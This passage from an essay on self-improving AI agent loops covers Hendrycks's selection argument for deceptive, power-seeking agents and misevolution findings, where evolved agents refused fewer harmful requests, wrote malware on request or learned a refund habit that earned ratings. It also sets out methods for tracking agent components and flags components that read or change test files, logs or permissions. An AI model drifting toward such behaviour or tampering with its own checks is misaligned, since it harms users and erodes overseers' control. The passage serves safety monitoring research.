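3. Competition between companies and between militaries will favour agents that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.
4. The forces that make animals cooperate will protect people only weakly. AIs are not our relatives, and once they are much more capable than we are, they may gain little from trading favours with us.

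If such agents also become more intelligent than people, he concludes, humanity could lose control of its future.

Self-improving loops satisfy the first two premises because they produce variants, record lineages, and copy the versions with high scores. The third premise is more doubtful because the developer chooses what counts as success, which makes the process more like breeding than natural selection. Dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are, partly because people preferred friendly ones. A developer can likewise give low scores to agents that deceive.

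But breeders also get traits they didn't choose. People who bred dogs for flat faces got dogs with breathing problems. The workflow search may be similar, since its designers scored workflows on accuracy and the highest-scoring one refused far fewer harmful requests. The reply therefore works only if the developer measures the right traits, and a trait like deception is hard to measure because it can affect the test.

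The comparison with breeding also doesn't account for competition between developers. One developer may select for safety, but if this makes its agents slower or less capable, customers may choose a rival's. The argument therefore depends partly on how much safety reduces performance. In the few experiments that measured this, the reduction was small. The warning about memory left coding performance unchanged, SafeEvolve reduced it only slightly, and better harnesses in Harmony Harness often improved both function and security. However, these remedies are partial and were tested on only a few benchmarks, and a fully effective protection may reduce performance more.

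The misevolution experiments support the claim that traits the score doesn't measure can get worse without anyone noticing. None of them shows selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, which would be a stronger claim. An agent that writes malware on request has become too obedient, and the refund habit earned good ratings without giving the agent more copies or more power.

### Control against creativity

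Every safety rule restricts what the search can find. For example, a ban on network access stops tools from leaking data over the network, but also from looking up current documentation. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), which Shao and colleagues cite, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman ask whether people can predictably control an open-ended search and still benefit from its creativity. Such a search is valuable because it produces things its designers did not foresee, but some of those things may be dangerous, and designers can't write specific rules against them in advance.

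In *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argue that an AI system that keeps changing is hard to predict and to keep aligned with what people want, and they call for safety measures designed for such systems. Testing an agent once before release is not enough if it continues to rewrite itself afterwards.

The operator can avoid part of the conflict by restricting the use of new components more than their invention. The loop can try out unusual tools in an isolated environment without access to real accounts or data, and the strict safety test can come before a version goes into use. It is harder to decide whether unsafe versions may become parents. The archive experiments suggest that a poor version sometimes leads to a good one, and the same could be true of an unsafe version. But its children may inherit the fault in a form that the tests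 do not detect. The cautious choice is to store unsafe versions for study but not use them as parents, although this means missing some discoveries.

In all of these arrangements, people still write the tests and decide what to restore. According to the survey of multimodal agents, it is an open question whether a loop could preserve a safety property over many rounds with no human influence on its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

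## Tracking which components persist and why

When a safety test fails, the operator has to find the change responsible. After 40 rounds, an agent may contain dozens of tools, instructions and rules. A component's age is weak evidence of its value. An old component may be essential, or it may remain only because nothing in the loop deleted it.

To understand why a component persists, the operator needs to know how many versions contain it, whether the agent uses it, whether it changes the results, and where it came from. Each needs its own measurement, because a tool can be in every version without any agent calling it, and an agent can call a tool on most tasks without solving more of them.

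### How widely a component spreads

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics in the 1990s to find out whether artificial-life simulations were really evolving. Each component gets a counter that grows while the component persists. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) uses two such counters in a simulated world where patterns of matter carry their own rules and take matter from one another. Each component is one set of rules, and its size is the amount of matter that follows them. For an agent's tools, a natural substitute for the amount of matter is p(t), the share of versions in generation t that contain the tool.

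Count-based activity adds up these shares:

A(t) = A(t − 1) + p(t)

Non-neutral activity grows only when the share rises, by the square of the rise:

N(t) = N(t − 1) + (p(t) − p(t − 1))² if p(t) > p(t − 1), and otherwise N(t) = N(t − 1)

Both counters go back to zero if the component disappears. (The original second formula also multiplies by the total amount of matter, which is set to 1 here. In Flow-Lenia the shares of all components add up to 1, but shares of versions need not, because one agent can have many tools.)

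Suppose a loop keeps five versions per generation. All of them have a file editor, which came with the starting agent, and a new text-search tool spreads from one version to three.

| Tool | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Count-based | Non-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Text search | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

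The search tool's two rises add 0.2² = 0.04 each. These figures exclude a tool's first appearance. Including it would raise the search tool's total to 0.12 and give the file editor 1.0 just for being part of the starting agent.

Count-based activity is high for tools that are old and widespread, while non-neutral activity is high for tools that are spreading. The file editor may still be necessary even though its non-neutral activity is zero, because a tool that every version already has cannot spread further.

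Non-neutral activity depends on how often the operator records the shares. If the search tool had gone from 0.2 to 0.6 in one generation, it would have scored 0.16 instead of 0.08. The measure also keeps growing when a tool's share goes up and down. A tool that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 for ten generations rises five times and scores 0.20, more than the search tool, even though its share shows no lasting increase. The operator should therefore plot the shares as well.

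The operator also has to decide when an edited tool is still the same tool. In Flow-Lenia, even a tiny difference makes two sets of rules count as different components, which Plantec and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A search tool that the agent improves every round would then look like a series of failures. If tools were tracked by name instead, a complete rewrite would inherit its predecessor's record. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) object more generally that activity statistics require someone to choose the components in advance, and that a component can later acquire a new function. Giving each tool a permanent ID and each revision its own number lets the operator track both, but someone still has to notice when a tool starts doing a different job.

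### What luck alone would produce

A useless component can also spread by chance. Suppose one of five versions has a tool that does nothing, and each version in the next generation copies a parent drawn at random. After two generations, there is about a 13% chance that at least three of the five versions have the tool. If 20 such tools each start in one version, two or three of them should spread that far. With 50 versions per generation, the same rise, from 20% to 60% of versions, would almost never happen by chance.

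Bedau and colleagues dealt with this problem in 1998 by adding a neutral shadow run, a copy of the simulation with selection turned off. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes how this works in Ecolab, a simulated ecology. Whenever the real populations change, the shadow applies the same changes to its species in random order. A species gains activity only to the extent that its real population exceeds its shadow population.

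The shadow also provides a threshold for counting new adaptations. Bedau and colleagues compared how often each level of activity occurred with and without selection, and set the threshold where the two frequency curves crossed. In Ecolab this was 50 individuals. Between 10 and 50, the curves were nearly equal, so a species in that range might have reached that size by chance.

An operator could make a randomised copy, or shadow, of an agent archive without calling a model. The archive records how many children each version had and which components each edit added or removed. The shadow keeps these numbers and edits but assigns the children to random parents from the same generation, skipping any edit to a tool that the new parent lacks. Making 1,000 shadows takes a few minutes. If a search tool spreads as far in 130 of them as it did in the real archive, its success is weak evidence of selection.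 If it does so in only two, selection very probably favoured the versions that contained it.

That still doesn't prove that the tool helped, because a useless component can hitchhike with a useful one. If one edit adds a useful search tool and a useless logging tool, and later versions inherit both, the two have identical histories and exceed the shadow by the same margin. Activity statistics should be more informative in a system that adds and removes skills one at a time, because each skill then has its own history.

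Without a shadow run, researchers can mistake chance for selection. Plantec and colleagues found that the number of different rule sets in Flow-Lenia grew less than proportionally with the mutation rate. They take this as a sign of competition, because they expect proportional growth without it. But types also displace each other by chance. In a standard model without selection, a tenfold rise in the mutation rate can raise the expected number of types in a sample of 100 from about 5 to only about 24. The Flow-Lenia result therefore doesn't show whether rule sets persisted because they were better or by chance.

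Activity statistics can also describe the state of a whole run. Standish combines the number of species, their average accumulated activity, and the share of species that have newly crossed the threshold. In Ecolab, new species continued to establish themselves only at intermediate mutation rates. At lower rates, old species accumulated activity without limit and nothing new appeared, while at higher rates, species died out before accumulating any activity. Bedau described a fourth pattern, in which diversity grows without limit. He found it in the fossil record but in none of the artificial-life models he tested, which included Tierra.

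The first two patterns would be useful warnings in an agent loop. If the tools from the first few rounds keep gaining activity and no new tool crosses the threshold, the search has probably stalled. If every tool disappears within a few rounds, the edits may be too disruptive for later tools to build on earlier ones. This use of the measures is adapted from artificial life, and the papers on SelfSearch, AIDE² and Harmony Harness don't test it, since they report neither activity statistics nor shadow runs.

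### Which components the agent uses

Counting tool use requires only a record of the agent's calls. In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues counted how often the final agents used the tools that the lineages had written, on 269 tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which an agent called each tool at least once.

| Tool | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive |
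|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-text replacement | 76.6 | 79.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Viewing a range of lines | 38.7 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 38.7 |
| Text search | 7.8 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 25.7 |
| Viewing a range of characters | 0.4 | 0.0 | n/a | n/a |
| Reader for editing records | 0.0 | 0.0 | n/a | n/a |

Averaged over the two lineages, the GPT agents viewed a range of lines on 40.3% of tasks and the DeepSeek agents on 33.8%. For text search, the averages were 8.6% for the GPT agents and 23.6% for the DeepSeek agents. These figures include failed calls but not searches through the command line, so the agents searched for text more often than the figures show.

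In one task, the GPT capability agent repaired a function in Sphinx, a documentation generator. It then used the search tool to find related tests and other code that called the function, and ran the tests. The tool had started as a way to search records of earlier editing sessions, but it was also useful for checking a bug fix.

Use also depends heavily on the kind of task. The DeepSeek agents used text search on 34% and 41% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but on 0% and 1% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. An operator who looked only at Terminal-Bench would conclude that the tool was unused.

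The log also has to cover self-modification, because a tool can help agents edit themselves even if they don't use it on tasks. In generation 6, the GPT adaptive lineage wrote such a tool, a reader for the records of earlier editing sessions. In generation 7, it used the reader to study the capability lineage's search tool and then copied that tool, while the capability lineage copied the reader. Over the next three generations, both lineages improved the reader with output limits, filters, and links between tool calls and their results. Neither final agent called the reader on any of the 269 tasks, so it would look useless in a log of task work alone.

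SelfSearch does not select by score. Each agent passes on its code, and a tool remains until a later agent removes it, so the reader tool's survival is not evidence that it improved performance. The wording of the goals may explain why only the GPT lineages built a reader. Their goal was an agent better able "to improve agents, including itself", while the DeepSeek instructions put solving tasks first. However, the two searches also used different models, so the cause is uncertain. The capability instructions included a warning against specialising in self-improvement sessions, yet the GPT capability lineage worked on its reader for its last four generations.

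An unused tool may still be a burden, because the model has to read its description. On SWE-bench Verified, the final GPT agents made about as many model calls per task as the starting agent but read 11 to 17% more text. The extra text might be tool descriptions, new instructions or longer tool output. Even so, the cost per task fell slightly.

The use of rules and instructions is harder to count, because the agent doesn't call them, but the operator can log when a rule's condition applies. For example, the final AIDE² agent adds recent error messages to its prompts only if at least 15% of its candidate solutions have had bugs. If the log shows that the bug rate never reached 15% on a set of tasks, the feature cannot have affected the results there. However, a rule can also apply constantly without affecting the results.

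### What happens when a component is removed

The final AIDE² agent has a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, which penalises each candidate according to its distance from the median score of the top candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded runs and found that it had never changed which candidate the agent chose, because the penalty leaves the candidates in the same order.

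For example, suppose the top three scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78, and the penalty is half the distance from the median, 0.80. The adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.77, so the order stays the same. Any penalty smaller than the full distance preserves the order, because a candidate above the median keeps part of its lead. With a penalty of 1.5 times the distance, the scores would be 0.75, 0.80 and 0.75, and the middle candidate would rank first.

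The rule is a neutral component, one that persists even though removing it would not change the score. It could stay because AIDE² accepts or rejects whole rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the agent drive its performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers. They add that this complexity can make the agents harder to put into production. A neutral component may become active later, for instance if a new edit increases the penalty.

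An operator can test a component by replaying recorded decisions, which requires no new model calls. This works for rules that choose among recorded options. If the replay leads to a different choice, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and the operator has to run the agent again from that point.

Most other components need a knock-out test. These tests undervalue components that can replace each other, like the two search skills in the earlier example, and overvalue components that depend on each other. In the first coding-agent example, the agent fixed 23 bugs instead of 18 after one edit added a search tool and an instruction to use it. Suppose the agent never calls the tool without the instruction. The table compares this pair with two search tools that do the same job.

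| Components A and B | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search tool and its instruction | 18 | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Two interchangeable search tools | 18 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

In the first case, removing either component loses five fixes, so single knock-outs credit the pair with ten fixes when it contributed five. In the second case, removing either one changes nothing, so the knock-outs credit the pair with none. The operator can detect both problems by calculating the interaction:

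interaction = both − only A − only B + neither

This gives 23 − 18 − 18 + 18 = 5 for the tool and its instruction, and 23 − 23 − 23 + 18 = −5 for the interchangeable tools. A positive result means the components depend on each other, and a negative one means they can substitute for each other.

Another approach, the Shapley value, divides credit fairly by adding the components one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. It gives every component 2.5 fixes in both cases. But the operator could safely remove one of the interchangeable tools, while removing the instruction would make the search tool useless. The log should therefore keep all four scores, because the average isn't enough to decide what to remove.

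Substitutes can be hard to spot because the model may improvise one. The SelfSearch agents could still search through the command line, so removing the text-search tool would probably have little effect on the number of tasks they solved. That result would show only that they didn't need this particular tool, since they might still depend on searching. After removing a component, the operator should therefore check what the agent did instead.

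A large agent has too many combinations of components to test them all. With 30 components, there are more than a billion. On 60 tasks, removing each component individually takes 1,800 runs, and removing every pair takes 26,100. Starting with groups is more practical. For example, an operator can remove all the search tools and block command-line searches. If performance falls clearly, the operator can test the members of the group separately. If it doesn't, the group probably has no large effect on these tasks, although 60 tasks are too few to rule out a small one.

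A knock-out should also measure cost and safety, not just the number of tasks solved. On the multilingual coding tasks, the final DeepSeek capability agent solved one task fewer than the starting agent, but it cost 53% less to run on the 37 tasks that both solved. If a tool is responsible for that saving, it would look neutral in a knock-out that counts only solved tasks. A component that affects safety would look neutral for the same reason, so the operator should run the safety set as well.

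Finally, removing a component from the finished agent shows only whether it helps that agent, not whether it helped earlier in the search. The SelfSearch reader does nothing on the benchmark tasks, but without it the adaptive lineage might not have copied the search tool. Testing this would require rerunning the whole search several times with the reader forbidden. That is affordable for SelfSearch, whose searches cost a few dollars each, but hardly for AIDE².

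### Where a component came from

Software developers use version-control systems such as Git to record every change to a program, and the same method works for agents. The operator stores each version with its parent's ID, the change to its code, and the logs and instructions given to the editing model. The parent IDs form a lineage tree. The operator can use the tree to find the first version with a given component and see what else the same edit changed.

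The tree also makes it quicker to find the cause of a safety failure. If a version fails and its ancestor 40 steps earlier passed, the operator can test the version halfway between them, then repeat this on whichever half contains the change from pass to fail. This takes about six tests instead of 39. It works only if the fault stayed in the lineage once it appeared, and if each test is large enough to give a reliable result.

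Researchers in artificial life have built tools for tracking lineages in much larger populations, such as hstrat, a Python library for simulations that run on many machines without a central record. Each individual carries a list of random tags, and every generation adds one. If one individual has the tags 7, 3, 9, 1 and another has 7, 3, 4, 6, their lineages probably separated after the second generation. The library discards some of the older tags to save space, so it dates a separation only approximately. A loop with a central archive doesn't need this method, because it can store every parent ID.

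The MODES toolbox filters out short-lived variants by keeping only individuals whose descendants are still present after a set time. It then measures how much this surviving group changes, how much of it is new, and how complex and diverse it is. López-Díaz and colleagues object that the toolbox is limited to specific systems and that some of its measures make sense only in Avida. The filter itself would be easy to apply to an agent archive, although it would also keep hitchhiking components. In generation 30, for example, an operator could examine only the versions from generation 20 that still have descendants.

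A tree of versions is incomplete if agents copy from other lineages. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* that a person has two genetic parents, but an idea can have any number of sources and can spread between people who aren't related. Tools in SelfSearch spread similarly. The GPT lineages exchanged the text-search tool and the reader in generation 7, but a tree of versions would show each tool appearing twice, as if both lineages had invented it.

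The operator therefore needs a separate record of each component's sources. SelfSearch's session records, which the agents can't edit, can show whether an agent read another lineage's tool before writing its own. The operator can also check by comparing the two tools' code.

To interpret a component's spread, we need to know whether lineages copied it. Three lineages that independently write a search tool each provide some evidence that agents need it, but if two of them copied it from the third, there is only one invention, and the copies may repeat its faults. Even separate inventions aren't always independent evidence. Both DeepSeek lineages added search, file viewing and text replacement in generation 1, but they used the same model and started from the same code and the same two editing records.

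### How different the versions really are

A large archive may contain many near-copies, which would make a component seem more successful than it is. If 30 of 50 versions have a tool but 28 of those 30 differ from one another by only a few words, the tool has survived in at most three distinct designs.

In the Harmony Harness paper, Yu and colleagues measured this for 137 variants from 34 runs on BaxBench, a secure-coding benchmark. They compared each pair in three ways: by short sequences of words and symbols, by program structure, and by whole lines. For each comparison, the distance is

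1 − (items in both versions) / (items in either version)

If two variants contain 1,000 distinct lines in total and share 950 of them, their distance by lines is 0.05. The overall distance gives a weight of 0.4 to the measure based on words and symbols and 0.3 to each of the other measures. Yu and colleagues then put two variants in the same group if they are connected by a chain of variants in which no step is longer than a chosen threshold.

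At a threshold of 0.05, the 137 variants form only nine groups. But the result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 112 | 30 | 9 | 7 |

The method also tends to put a whole lineage in one group. If each of ten successive edits changes the code by a distance of 0.04, all the versions are in the same group at the 0.05 threshold, even though the first and last may be 0.40 apart. The variants include intermediate steps that the loop never scored, each one edit from its neighbours, and these lower the number of groups further. On average, a variant was 0.345 from the others but only 0.014 from its nearest neighbour. Nine is therefore a reasonable count of clusters at this threshold, but not of useful designs.

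Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between differences in code and differences in scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some pairs of variants that counted as near-copies had very different scores. This suggests that differences in code are a poor guide to differences in behaviour, but the evidence is limited because only 31 variants had scores and the 465 pairs among them are not independent. If each score comes from the 28 search tasks, chance could account for roughly a third of the variation in scores, which would weaken any correlation.

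Much of the difference in code was rewording. The average distance was 0.42 for words and symbols and 0.43 for lines, but only 0.16 for program structure. Yu and colleagues consider structural distance the most informative of the three measures, although it predicted differences in scores no better than the other two.

They also labelled the variants by type of change, such as planning, retries or security, mostly by searching for keywords in the editing model's description of its work. By this measure, 78% of the labelled variants changed how the agent builds and checks code, and 64% changed something about security. These figures depend on what the model wrote. A variant gets the security label if the model discusses security but edits only a comment, and it may not get the retries label if the model adds retries without using the word. The list of changed files gives a partial check because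 it doesn't depend on the model's description.

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour instead, such as which tools the agents call and which tasks they pass. Two versions that each pass 36 of 60 tasks may pass the same 36 or share as few as 12, and neither their scores nor their code would show how many they share. One evolved harness planned seven different workflows over 28 tasks, but all the code measures counted it as a single design.

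They also suggest recording the number of groups and the distance to the nearest neighbour after every generation, next to the held-out scores. These measures have no neutral baseline, so a value such as nine groups is meaningful only when compared over time or between runs. They advise against using diversity as a goal, because a model could increase it by rewriting text at random.

### What to record

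Like test logs, these records should come from software that the agent can't edit. The operator should also keep them out of the selection rule, for the same reason that the rule shouldn't use the output of a detector meant only to observe. One entry per component per generation is enough.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Permanent ID and revision | Search tool, revision 3 |
| Origin | Version 2, written after the agent ran out of steps while opening files |
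| Source, if copied | None |
| Other changes in the same edit | An instruction to search before opening files |
| Share of versions that contain it | 3 of 5 |
| Shadow runs in which it spread as far | 130 of 1,000 |
| Use on tasks | 22 of 60 |
| Use while editing agents | 3 of 5 sessions |
| Latest knock-out, with date and model | 18 bugs fixed without it, 23 with it; no change in safety |
| Known substitutes or dependencies | Needs the instruction |

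Knock-outs take far more computation than the other entries, so the operator can save them for versions that are about to go into use and for components that look suspicious. These signs call for a closer look:

- A component spreads much further than in the shadow runs, but removing it changes nothing. It may have a substitute, or it may have spread because the same edit added something useful.
- Agents continue to edit a component that they never use on tasks. It may help them edit themselves, or the search may be wasting effort on it.
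- Removing a component improves the score or the safety results.
- Use of a tool suddenly stops. Something it depends on may have changed, or a new tool may have replaced it.
- The same code appears in two lineages without any record of copying. The agents may be sharing information in a way that the log doesn't cover.
- The number of groups falls while held-out scores stay flat. The search may be producing near-copies of one design.
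- A component reads or changes test files, logs or permissions. A person should inspect it at once, even if only one version contains it.
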